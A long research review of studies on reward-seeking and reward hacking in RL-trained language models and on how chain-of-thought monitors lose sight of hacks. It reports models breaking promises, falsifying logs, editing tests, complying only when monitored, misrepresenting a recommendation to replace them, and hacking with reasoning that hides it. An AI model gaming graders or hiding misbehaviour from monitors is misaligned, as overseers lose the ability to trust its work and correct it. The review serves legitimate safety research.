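Reading transcripts gives only a rough idea of how common reward-seeking is. The full paper on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes counts for two o3 checkpoints on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained the action without the reasoning. The rates were nearly the same for both checkpoints, although the experiment described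 below found a large difference between them.

Researchers also cannot simply tell the model in the prompt what the grader rewards, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose whatever it thinks the evaluators want to see. In one transcript, the model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that, which could be mistaken for loyalty to users.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

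Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training, using the synthetic documents described earlier (SDF). Their method has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a feature of code with two options, neither of which is correct. For example, a Python program can build a list with a compact expression, called a list comprehension, or with an explicit loop.
2. They choose a rival to the grader. It is either the people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU law that should matter little to a model writing code.
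3. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and another 4,600 in which the rival prefers loops. It also writes a second collection with the preferences reversed.
4. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on the first collection and a second copy on the other.
5. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

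The result is a difference between two rates:

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the rival doesn't − rate of comprehensions when the rival wants them and the grader doesn't

The gap ranges from 100 points, for a model that always sides with the grader, to −100, for one that always sides with the rival. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, regardless of its own habits.

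The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, because a model that read them might just imitate the behaviour. They include a rival because beliefs about one party spread to others. In early experiments without a rival, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model that wants to help users might infer that they like whatever the grader likes. Giving the grader and the rival conflicting preferences rules out that explanation.

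### What changed during o3's RL

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three coding features, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during RL against all three rivals. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but the results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that include an ethical dilemma.

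The increase might have occurred because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs don't fully rule this out, because a gap between two equally matched parties stays near zero however well the model recalls their preferences. Højmark and colleagues separately investigated this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents, and found that neither adequately explained the increase.

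Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool but can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use it. A model that keeps its promise has to report that it couldn't finish. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

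| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and rose by a factor of about 68 at the late one. The belief also made a larger difference at the late checkpoint in Log Falsification, the test about falsifying records to avoid a penalty.

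When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early checkpoint. A developer who ran only that version would have concluded that RL had made the model more honest, but the other version suggested the opposite. In one transcript from the other version, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the task would probably be graded by unit tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway.

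The absolute rates are less informative than the gap between them. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its original level, probably because they all discussed honesty and made it more salient. For the late checkpoint, believing that the grader rewards finishing left the rate close to its original level, and believing that it rewards honesty caused most of the change.

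These results come from one RL run, and the earliest checkpoint had already been through part of it. They therefore support the claim that RL amplifies reward-seeking, but provide little evidence about whether RL creates it. Reward-seeking may have been present at a lower level before RL began.

### After training to hack

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on two models provided by Redwood Research, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 trained with RL on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests. Between the original and trained models, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions against loops rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

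The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than that one hack. Learning to hack had made them more responsive to a grader's coding preferences, which are unrelated to hacking. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which agrees with the measurements. But the documents were all about OpenAI, which may partly explain why they affected Kimi, a Moonshot model, less.

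This experiment compares extra RL on hackable tasks with no extra training. A third condition, with the same amount of RL on tasks the model couldn't hack, would show whether the gap widened because of the hacking or simply because of the extra RL.

### The missing distilled model

The main experiments include no distilled models, so the study can't show whether a student acquires its teacher's dependence on beliefs about the grader. This missing control matters most for the claim that only RL produces that dependence.

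The study's experiments to check the method do provide some evidence about imitation. The researchers used SFT to turn gpt-oss-120b into three models, each meant to please one party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. They then tested whether the gaps correctly identified the party each model was meant to please. On short Python problems, the gaps did so for all three models. For instance, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points when the grader was set against the user. On the other three sets of tasks, the method failed only with the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader over the user.

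SFT was therefore enough to make a model's behaviour follow its beliefs about a particular party. In the SFT examples, the model could read each party's preferences in documents while it worked, but it also acted on beliefs that it acquired through later training. This weakens the argument that a student copies only the wording.

It doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b with RL, and the original model already tended to favour the grader. The leadership-pleasing model provides stronger evidence than the grader-pleasing one, since SFT had to work against that tendency. The researchers had also selected and rewritten the examples to display the intended loyalty, whereas a distilled model learns from ordinary traces in which loyalty to the grader may rarely affect the answer. The researchers suspect that such a small amount of SFT taught surface patterns rather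 than deep preferences.

Olmo 3 is a more natural comparison, because its pre-RL checkpoint had learned largely by imitating QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. vigji tried to reproduce the o3 effect in Olmo 3 but could not. However, *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) found that Olmo's remarks about being evaluated increased during RL. If both results are right, RL can make a model write more about tests without making it follow the grader more.

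For Olmo, then, a pre-RL checkpoint might be an adequate stand-in for the RL-trained model on this trait, but only because RL seems to have changed little. A failed replication of this method is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the documents didn't work. Olmo may also have had too little RL for the effect to appear.

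Researchers could test this more decisively with the models from Redwood by fine-tuning the original gpt-oss-120b on traces from the version that learned to hack, then measuring the gap again. If the gap rose from 33 points to around 86, imitation would have passed on the sensitivity as well as the hacks. If the student hacked as often as its teacher but its gap stayed near 33, that would be the best evidence so far for the critics of distilled models. Training a second student only on traces without hacks would show whether the sensitivity can spread without examples of hacking.

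### When RL should favour reward-seeking

Whether results from o3 apply to other models depends on why RL favoured reward-seeking. Several researchers study this question using mathematics from the study of evolution.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form, a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, and that appears in a share p of answers, this is:

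pressure on the trait = p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

RL can change how common a trait is even when the reward doesn't depend on that trait. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait was made more common among either the good actions or the bad ones. RL raised the trait's frequency when it was more common among good actions and lowered it when it was more common among bad ones. When no action had the trait, so that p was zero, training could not change p.

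If an honest approach and a reward-seeking one always earn the same reward, training favours neither. Reward-seeking grows when thinking about the grader helps a model score better, for example by leading it to check cases that hidden tests are likely to cover.

*Physics of RL*, Meinke's mathematical model of the process, adds that this advantage changes during training. The model divides answers into those that reason about reward and those that use methods specific to the task. The outcome depends on four quantities:

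- **Starting frequency:** how often the model reasons about reward before RL.
- **Skill gap:** how much better it scores when it does.
- **Learnability:** how quickly each approach improves with practice. An approach gets more practice the more often the model uses it.
- **Transfer:** how much practice on one task helps on others.

With a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage that the task-specific method improves too slowly to erase, or if the two start equal and reward-seeking improves faster. Both are less likely when reward-seeking is rare at the start, because rare behaviour spreads slowly at first and the task-specific method may catch up in the meantime.

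Training on a variety of tasks favours the general habit of asking what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one task, because practising the habit on one task also strengthens it on the others. Suppose it strengthens the habit on each other task by 5% as much. With equal practice on 100 tasks, the habit on any one task grows 1 + 99 × 0.05 ≈ 6 times as fast as it would from that task's practice alone. If the total amount of training is fixed, each task gets a hundredth of it, so a single-task trick improves at 1% of the speed it would if all the training were on its task, and the general habit at about 6%.

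Meinke therefore predicts that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In the simulations, training on more tasks could make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start. The number of tasks needed for it to prevail rose by about the same factor each time its starting frequency fell tenfold. The result also held when tasks differed in difficulty and similarity, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as the direct methods.

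The model's weak point is its assumption that getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach, which Meinke calls probably quite unrealistic. An AI that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the code. Including this effect would favour reward-seeking further. A commenter countered that thinking about the grader takes extra effort, so if it adds little to a skill the AI needs anyway, RL might develop only the skill. The commenter also noted that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, is useful across many tasks, so varied training should strengthen many general skills that nobody worries about.

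In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues used actual RL runs to check their method for measuring training pressures. They also predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Meinke is an author of this paper, the o3 study and the earlier model, so their agreement is less independent than it may appear.

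This theory does not imply that every slight tendency will grow. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on games in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When the models tried the hammer often enough, RL taught them to use it where it was the better choice, and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible play. When they rarely tried it, RL kept rewarding the key and cut the already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half. Reward-seeking that is useful only in rare situations could disappear in the same way.

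The theory also doesn't predict that a model will come to care about reward in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motivations that would do equally well under RL. A model could instead pursue something closely linked to its score, and documents about graders might then fail to reveal that motivation.

This work suggests that when a distilled model later goes through RL, the teacher's traces help set how often the model reasons about graders at the start. Copying a teacher that often does so could therefore give reward-seeking a head start. Geodesic argues more generally that researchers should examine a model's alignment just before heavy RL, when pretraining and early SFT have already shaped it.

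### Compliance that depends on being watched

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the starting point can matter. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model, a set of traits that each seem harmless. The traits included a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the training examples showed the model behaving differently when unobserved.

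The researchers then ran RL on tasks where company policy conflicted with helping the user. In one of them, a sales assistant had to recommend a paid plan to people who needed only the free one. The reward covered the quality of the work and compliance with the policy. Every training episode was monitored, so always complying and complying only when watched would earn exactly the same reward. The outcome measure was:

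oversight gap = compliance rate when monitored − compliance rate when unmonitored

| Company policy | Gap before RL | Average gap after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Send questions on sensitive subjects to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |
| Leave errors in the code of non-paying users | 1 point | 61 points |

The runs behind these averages differed widely. With the policy on code errors, one of the four runs ended with a gap of only 2 points. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so with more training the model might have learned to comply whether or not anyone was watching.

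The equation for hitchhiking traits suggests why the gap grew even though the reward did not favour complying only when watched. Before RL, the model seldom followed the policies, and when it did, it usually reasoned that breaking the rules under observation could end its deployment and stop it from helping future users. A judge assigned this motive to 71% to 100% of the compliant answers, depending on the task. Rewarding compliance therefore also rewarded that reasoning. By a stricter measure, this reasoning accompanied 92% to 100% of monitored compliance by the end of RL, up from between 2% and 26% before it.

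A control model without the implanted traits went through the same RL. Afterwards, its behaviour did not depend on oversight in two of the three tasks. In the sales task it did somewhat, but mostly because the model was following the policy rather than reasoning about who was watching. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that RL alone did not cause the effect but amplified a tendency that earlier training had implanted. However, the control had received far less fine-tuning, so the difference could be due to the amount of that training rather than its content.

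That seed came from training on documents and examples, so the model's behaviour already depended slightly on oversight before this RL started. Researchers who examined only that earlier version could have found the dependence in two of the tasks. In the third, they would have seen the model comply in 1% of monitored episodes and no unmonitored ones, which would have given them little reason to expect a gap of 61 points.

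The effect carried over between the three tasks, but not to an outside test in which the model had to summarise a recommendation that it be replaced. In that test, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of episodes before RL and less often afterwards. The procedure worked on Qwen3.8-27B, worked in part on a larger Qwen model, and failed on Nvidia's Nemotron models.

Højmark and colleagues also cite two examples from Anthropic of models that show signs of awareness of graders, though they were not built for such experiments. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers steered the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader,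 its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Neither result measures reward-seeking directly.

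## Reasoning that stops revealing what is rewarded

A model that acts on a guess about its grader without writing the guess down is a problem for anyone who relies on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict or detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking in coding tasks, and that reading the chain of thought can work far better than looking only at actions and outputs. It also found that training a model against such a monitor can lead to obfuscated reasoning, where the misbehaviour continues but the monitor no longer detects it.

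The leap-year task shows how a model's reasoning can fail to reveal its behaviour. Suppose a model hard-codes the answers for the three tested years. It might write in its chain of thought that only those years matter, or it might work through the full leap-year rule without mentioning the tests. The code passes either way, so RL strengthens both kinds of reasoning equally. The reward favours reasoning that mentions the hack only if the model needs to write about the hack to find it or carry it out. When the hack is easy, the model doesn't need to write about it, and even weak pressure on the text can decide which kind of reasoning becomes common.

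Training can create this pressure in at least three ways. A developer may score the reasoning itself, on purpose or by accident. A developer may score only the output, but with a flawed reward that reinforces something the prompt doesn't ask for. Or a KL penalty may hold the reasoning close to its original form while the reward changes the answer.

### How much a monitor can learn from the reasoning

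Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also sees the chain of thought. They prove that the gain in accuracy from seeing the reasoning, which they call the uplift, has a limit:

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(misbehaviour; reasoning | prompt))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about whether the output misbehaves, once the reader knows the prompt. If I is zero, the reasoning cannot raise the monitor's accuracy, and if I is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), it can raise it by at most 20 percentage points.

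Reasoning can shape a model's output and still be useless to a monitor. For example, the reasoning might determine which algorithm a program uses without showing whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore conclude that information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

Real monitors, unlike ideal ones, may also predict the wrong output from the reasoning, or fail to recognise misbehaviour in an output they predicted correctly. A better monitor can reduce both errors, but it can't recover information that the reasoning doesn't contain.

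### Scoring the reasoning itself

Google accidentally demonstrated this in its own training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

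During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Hacking probably increased, but someone judging the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

The figures also suggest that the penalty did little to stop the hacks that the model discussed openly. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on reasoning caused their decline.

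Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other companies have made similar mistakes. In May 2026, OpenAI published an investigation of chains of thought it had accidentally graded during RL. The effect may vary in size between model families. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought, which might make them respond more strongly to a penalty on the text.

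Anwar and colleagues deliberately scored reasoning during RL on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to test the effect. They built three environments with known flaws and compared several rewards, including the task reward alone. Another added a monitor reward, which was higher when a monitor judged from the reasoning that the model was not hacking. A third added both the monitor reward and a bonus for mutual information between the reasoning and the output.

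| Environment and its flaw | Task reward alone | Monitor reward added | Information bonus also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, where only two of three tests count | No sharp fall in monitor accuracy reported | Accuracy falls | Hacking disappears |
| Hard maths, where any negative answer passes | Accuracy falls sharply | Falls further | Hacking never emerges |
| Translating theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where any statement that compiles passes | Accuracy falls sharply | Falls further | Hacking falls but continues |

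To make sure the models tried the hacks, the researchers fine-tuned the Python model on examples of hacking and gave the maths model hints in its prompt. The results therefore concern what happens to a model's reasoning once it has found a hack, not whether it would find one unaided.

On the Python problems, hacking fell for about 400 steps under the monitor reward, and a developer who stopped the run during that time would have counted it as a success. Then the model went back to hacking, with reasoning that the monitor judged to be honest.

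General measures of reasoning quality did not reveal the problem either. A judge scored the final chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (how completely they set out the steps to the answer). On the maths problems, adding the monitor reward raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, even though the monitor became less accurate. Legibility stayed close to 4 in every environment. Clear, detailed reasoning can evidently still mislead a reader about the answer that follows.

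The information bonus rewards a close connection between a particular chain of thought and its answer. For each answer in a group of sixteen, it is essentially:

bonus = log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average of p(answer | reasoning) over the group)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 on average across the group, the bonus is log 4, or about 1.4. A stock hack that has a probability of 0.8 after any of the sixteen chains of thought gets a bonus of log 1, or zero. The researchers also divide the bonus by the answer's length and cap the result. Nobody has to label which answers are hacks, so a developer could use the bonus without knowing what the model might exploit.

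With the bonus, monitors stayed accurate even though the model was still training against one. On the Python and maths problems, their final accuracy nearly matched that of a comparison method using the true labels. The bonus worked less well in Lean, where mutual information and monitor accuracy were only weakly related. This is possible because information about the output does not always reveal misbehaviour.

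A model could also increase the bonus by repeating its answer in its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions, using prompts that described what the grader rewarded. Under one of these prompts, 55.1% of chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 3.8% under the ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and they conclude that current models don't generally exploit the bonus. But the increase in repetition is a reason for caution, because a model can drift towards the easiest way of earning a reward without writing that it intends to.

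### A flawed reward for the output

In the maths and Lean environments, monitor accuracy fell sharply even when training used only the task reward, which did not score the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen when developers train a model to produce safe-looking outputs. First, the model may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning.

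*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a flawed reward is enough by itself to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Yan and Hewitt trained each model twice from the same starting point, once with a true reward and once with a flawed one. The prompts were identical, and the training objective included neither a monitor nor a KL penalty, so differences in the reasoning came from the choice of reward. Many earlier tests instead put a misleading cue in the prompt, and a monitor can do well on those just by noticing that the chain of thought mentions the cue.

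| Task | What the true reward pays for | What the flawed reward pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Staying within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Giving equal scores to two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the response from Gemini to the one from Claude |
| Coding | Passing all ten tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

The models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Each task had a set number of training steps, from 120 for length to 800 for coding, and the results are averages over three runs. By the end of training, the models with the flawed reward hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged only 18% of the hacks.

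On the length task, answers could be three times as long as the limit while the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. On the coding task, the monitor could find the fault when the reasoning included a draft of the program, but in some runs the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check.

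A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained some sign of what was rewarded. GPT-5.6 Luna did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 mini on the length and coding tasks, but no better on the judging task.

Yan and Hewitt attribute this to a model reasoning mostly about what is in its prompt, even while it learns to produce whatever earns reward. The prompt asked for a short answer, so the model kept reasoning about short answers. To test whether the contradiction between the prompt and the reward caused the problem, they removed the word limit from the prompt and trained the models again. gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron became harder to monitor, but gpt-oss-120b became easier to monitor because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer. A reward can therefore make reasoning uninformative even when it doesn't directly contradict the prompt.

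In another experiment, they gave the original, untrained models chains of thought written by the trained ones and let them complete the answers. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit about as often after reasoning that never mentioned the flawed reward as after reasoning that stated it. Reasoning that left out the reward therefore still affected the answer, partly by listing so many topics, but it didn't help a monitor.

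These flawed rewards are harsher than most mistakes in real graders. In Countdown-Code, an honest solution earned full marks, and the loophole was another way to earn them. Here, correct code earned nothing, so the models had to depart from the prompt to get any reward. Under real graders with milder flaws, a model's reasoning might diverge from its behaviour more slowly, or only on problems it can't solve honestly.

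### Putting the reward into words

If models reason mainly about their prompts, a developer could make the reasoning more informative by describing the reward in the prompt. But developers often don't know which behaviour a flawed reward reinforces. Yan and Hewitt infer it from the training run. They save answers and rewards throughout the run, then select the five prompts on which the rewards varied most. A language model reads these examples and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the one that most increases the original model's reward when added to the prompt.

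They then restart from the original model and add the description to the prompt for half of its attempts. Training rewards the model for the resulting reasoning and answers as if the description had not been there, so it learns to write about the reward when it sees an ordinary prompt. The other half omit the description because, when every attempt included it, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward. High-scoring and low-scoring attempts then did not differ in whether they mentioned the reward, so training could not reinforce mentioning it.

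Yan and Hewitt measure monitorability with two scores from 0 to 1. Both combine how often the monitor raises an alarm when it should with how often it stays silent when it should. One is for detecting hacks, with a correction for hacks that happen under the true reward too. The other is for identifying which of the two rewards trained the model. A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.25 on the second measure, so the average of 0.17 before the repair was worse than guessing. The table gives averages over the three models:

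| Task | Hacking under the flawed reward, before and after repair | Detecting hacks, before and after | Identifying the reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| Average | 87% → 79% | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The average gain is 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure, mainly because the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks instead of 18%. The reasoning now contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The two coding scores differ so much because an answer that fails every test doesn't count as a hack. A monitor that correctly recognises an attempt to write faulty code therefore loses marks if the code fails every test.

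The repair makes hacking visible but hardly reduces it, so a developer would still have to act on the warnings. It also caused false alarms about the controls, especially on the judging task. It did not help with gpt-oss-120b on the length task, though that model's hacking rate fell from 100% before the repair to 45% after it.

### A KL penalty on the reasoning

A KL penalty can also put pressure on the reasoning even when no grader reads it. In some runs by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the prompt described three hacks and told Olmo 3 32B not to use them. Without the penalty, the model usually discussed the hack in its chain of thought. With the penalty, it reasoned as if trying to solve the problem and then submitted a hack anyway, although the prompt stressed that its reasoning must match its output. The researchers did not claim that the penalty caused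 the difference, because they had made only a few comparisons.

UK AISI published a follow-up, *KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, in June 2026 (CoT is chain of thought). It calls reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't match the output, for example when a model hacks without mentioning it in its reasoning. The team repeated the experiment with three random seeds for Olmo 3 32B, and the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the KL penalty. In a single-seed run with Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

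The penalty has this effect because it applies to every token, including those in the reasoning. It is equivalent to giving each token an extra reward of:

−β × log (p(token) under the current model / p(token) under the reference model)

With the team's β of 0.02, making a token 100 times more likely than it was under the reference model adds about 0.09 to the penalty. That is small next to the reward of 4 for passing the tests, and the penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the training loss. But open and silent hacks both get the same reward, so a small difference in penalty can determine which one training favours.

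An invented example shows when silent hacks should become more common than open ones. Suppose the reference model writes ordinary reasoning 99.9% of the time and follows it with a hack once in 1,000 attempts. In the other 0.1% of cases, it reasons about the hack and then uses it half the time. Silent hacks therefore have a probability of about 0.1% under the reference model, and open hacks 0.05%. If training with a fixed reference model reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded kinds of answer stays the same as under the reference model. Silent hacks would then end up about twice as common as open ones. If the reference model followed ordinary reasoning with a hack only once in 10,000 attempts, open hacks would instead be about five times as common as silent ones.

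So the effect depends on whether a model can produce the hack without first writing about it. UK AISI tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini in several environments with known exploits. The models almost always found the exploits when asked to do so without reasoning. Current models are more capable, so they probably don't need to write out their reasoning to use simple hacks.

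The team also applied the penalty only to the code, not the reasoning. By the logic of the example, this should favour open hacking, because the reference model is more likely to write a hack after reasoning about one. The rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, so the penalty on the reasoning seems to be an important cause but not the only one. This also fits the high rate in Qwen2.5-32B without any penalty.

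UK AISI nearly eliminated the problem with another remedy, deducting 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning and output did not match. Google's accidental penalty also scored the reasoning, but it had the opposite effect. A framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind offers an explanation. Scoring the reasoning causes trouble when the model can't score well while describing what it must do to earn its reward for the output. Google's penalty discouraged the model from describing its shortcuts, whereas UK AISI's deduction encouraged the model to describe them. UK AISI remains unsure whether a model would eventually learn to satisfy the judge in some other way.

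Models that hacked with faithful reasoning scored about three times higher on the team's tests of wider misalignment than models that hacked without saying so in their reasoning. The first group may have learned a broader willingness to misbehave, while the second may have memorised a trick. But some of the difference could be an artefact, because misalignment is harder to detect in a model that doesn't write about its aims.

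These results come from a few runs with three simple hacks that worked on every problem. It is also unclear how often these conditions arise in practice, since companies rarely disclose whether they use a KL penalty. Among the open models, DeepSeek-R1 had only a weak penalty and Olmo 3 Think had none.

### What a distilled model can show

A distilled model can have uninformative reasoning without receiving a reward. If a teacher writes about staying within a word limit and then exceeds it, SFT trains the student to do the same. Keeping only high-scoring traces would not remove this mismatch when the score comes from the flawed reward. Researchers could study the resulting text, test monitors on it and look inside the student for signs of the hack that the text omits.

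Filtering could even make a student harder to monitor than its teacher. If a developer distilled the model from Google's run and discarded every trace whose reasoning mentions a hack, about 11 of every 100 hacks would get through at the start of the run, and 36 by the end. The student would see only these silent hacks. Nobody has yet tested whether a student learns to hack silently in this way, but the experiment would require only SFT.

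Someone who has only the finished student can't tell how the reasoning became uninformative, or whether the teacher ever wrote about the hack. They also can't use Yan and Hewitt's method for describing a reward, because it needs answers and rewards from the training run.

**On-policy distillation is a partial exception.** UK AISI points out that it can put pressure on the chain of thought, much as a KL penalty does, so the small Qwen3 models have already had pressure on their reasoning. But that pressure pushed them towards their teacher's way of writing rather than towards whatever would pass a flawed test.

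A distilled model's reasoning can also stop revealing what is rewarded once the model is trained with RL, even though it first learned by imitation. Anwar and colleagues report similar results on the Python problems for a distilled DeepSeek model, and Drori and colleagues found obfuscation when they trained Qwen3-8B.

All of these experiments start from models that had already been trained, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the new reward alone. OpenAI had already trained the gpt-oss models with RL, while UK AISI's Olmo checkpoint had been through SFT but no RL. The team suspects that Qwen2.5-32B hacked silently even without a KL penalty because earlier fine-tuning had taught it to write correct reasoning for similar problems. If so, distilled models may be especially prone to silent hacking in later RL, since developers usually train them on large numbers of correct, honest-looking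 solutions.

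## What a distilled model keeps of its teacher

Findings about a distilled model's internals carry over to RL-trained models only to the extent that the two work similarly. Several studies have compared how imitation and RL change a model's internals, but nearly all concern mathematics and styles of reasoning, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

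Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model's improvement without changing the base model's weights. Instead they steered the base model, which means adding a vector (a fixed pattern of numbers) to its internal activity while it writes. If a few well-timed pushes are enough, the base model could already carry out the steps and had only lacked the habit of using them at the right moment. The method has four steps:

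1. They sort the sentences in the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, according to the model's internal activity. One category might be checking an intermediate result.
2. They feed the same chains of thought to the base model and find the points where the two models would write different next tokens.
3. For each category, they train a vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token at those points.
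4. The base model then solves new problems. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determines the category, and the researchers add that category's vector to the base model.

The outcome measure is:

gain recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Three of the nine reasoning models tested started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and had almost the same final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems easier than those in MATH500.

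| Model | Training | GSM8K accuracy: base → steered base → reasoning model | Gain recovered on GSM8K | Gain recovered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 69.5% → 95.5% → 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's traces | 69.4% → 78.4% → 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7% → 77.9% → 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

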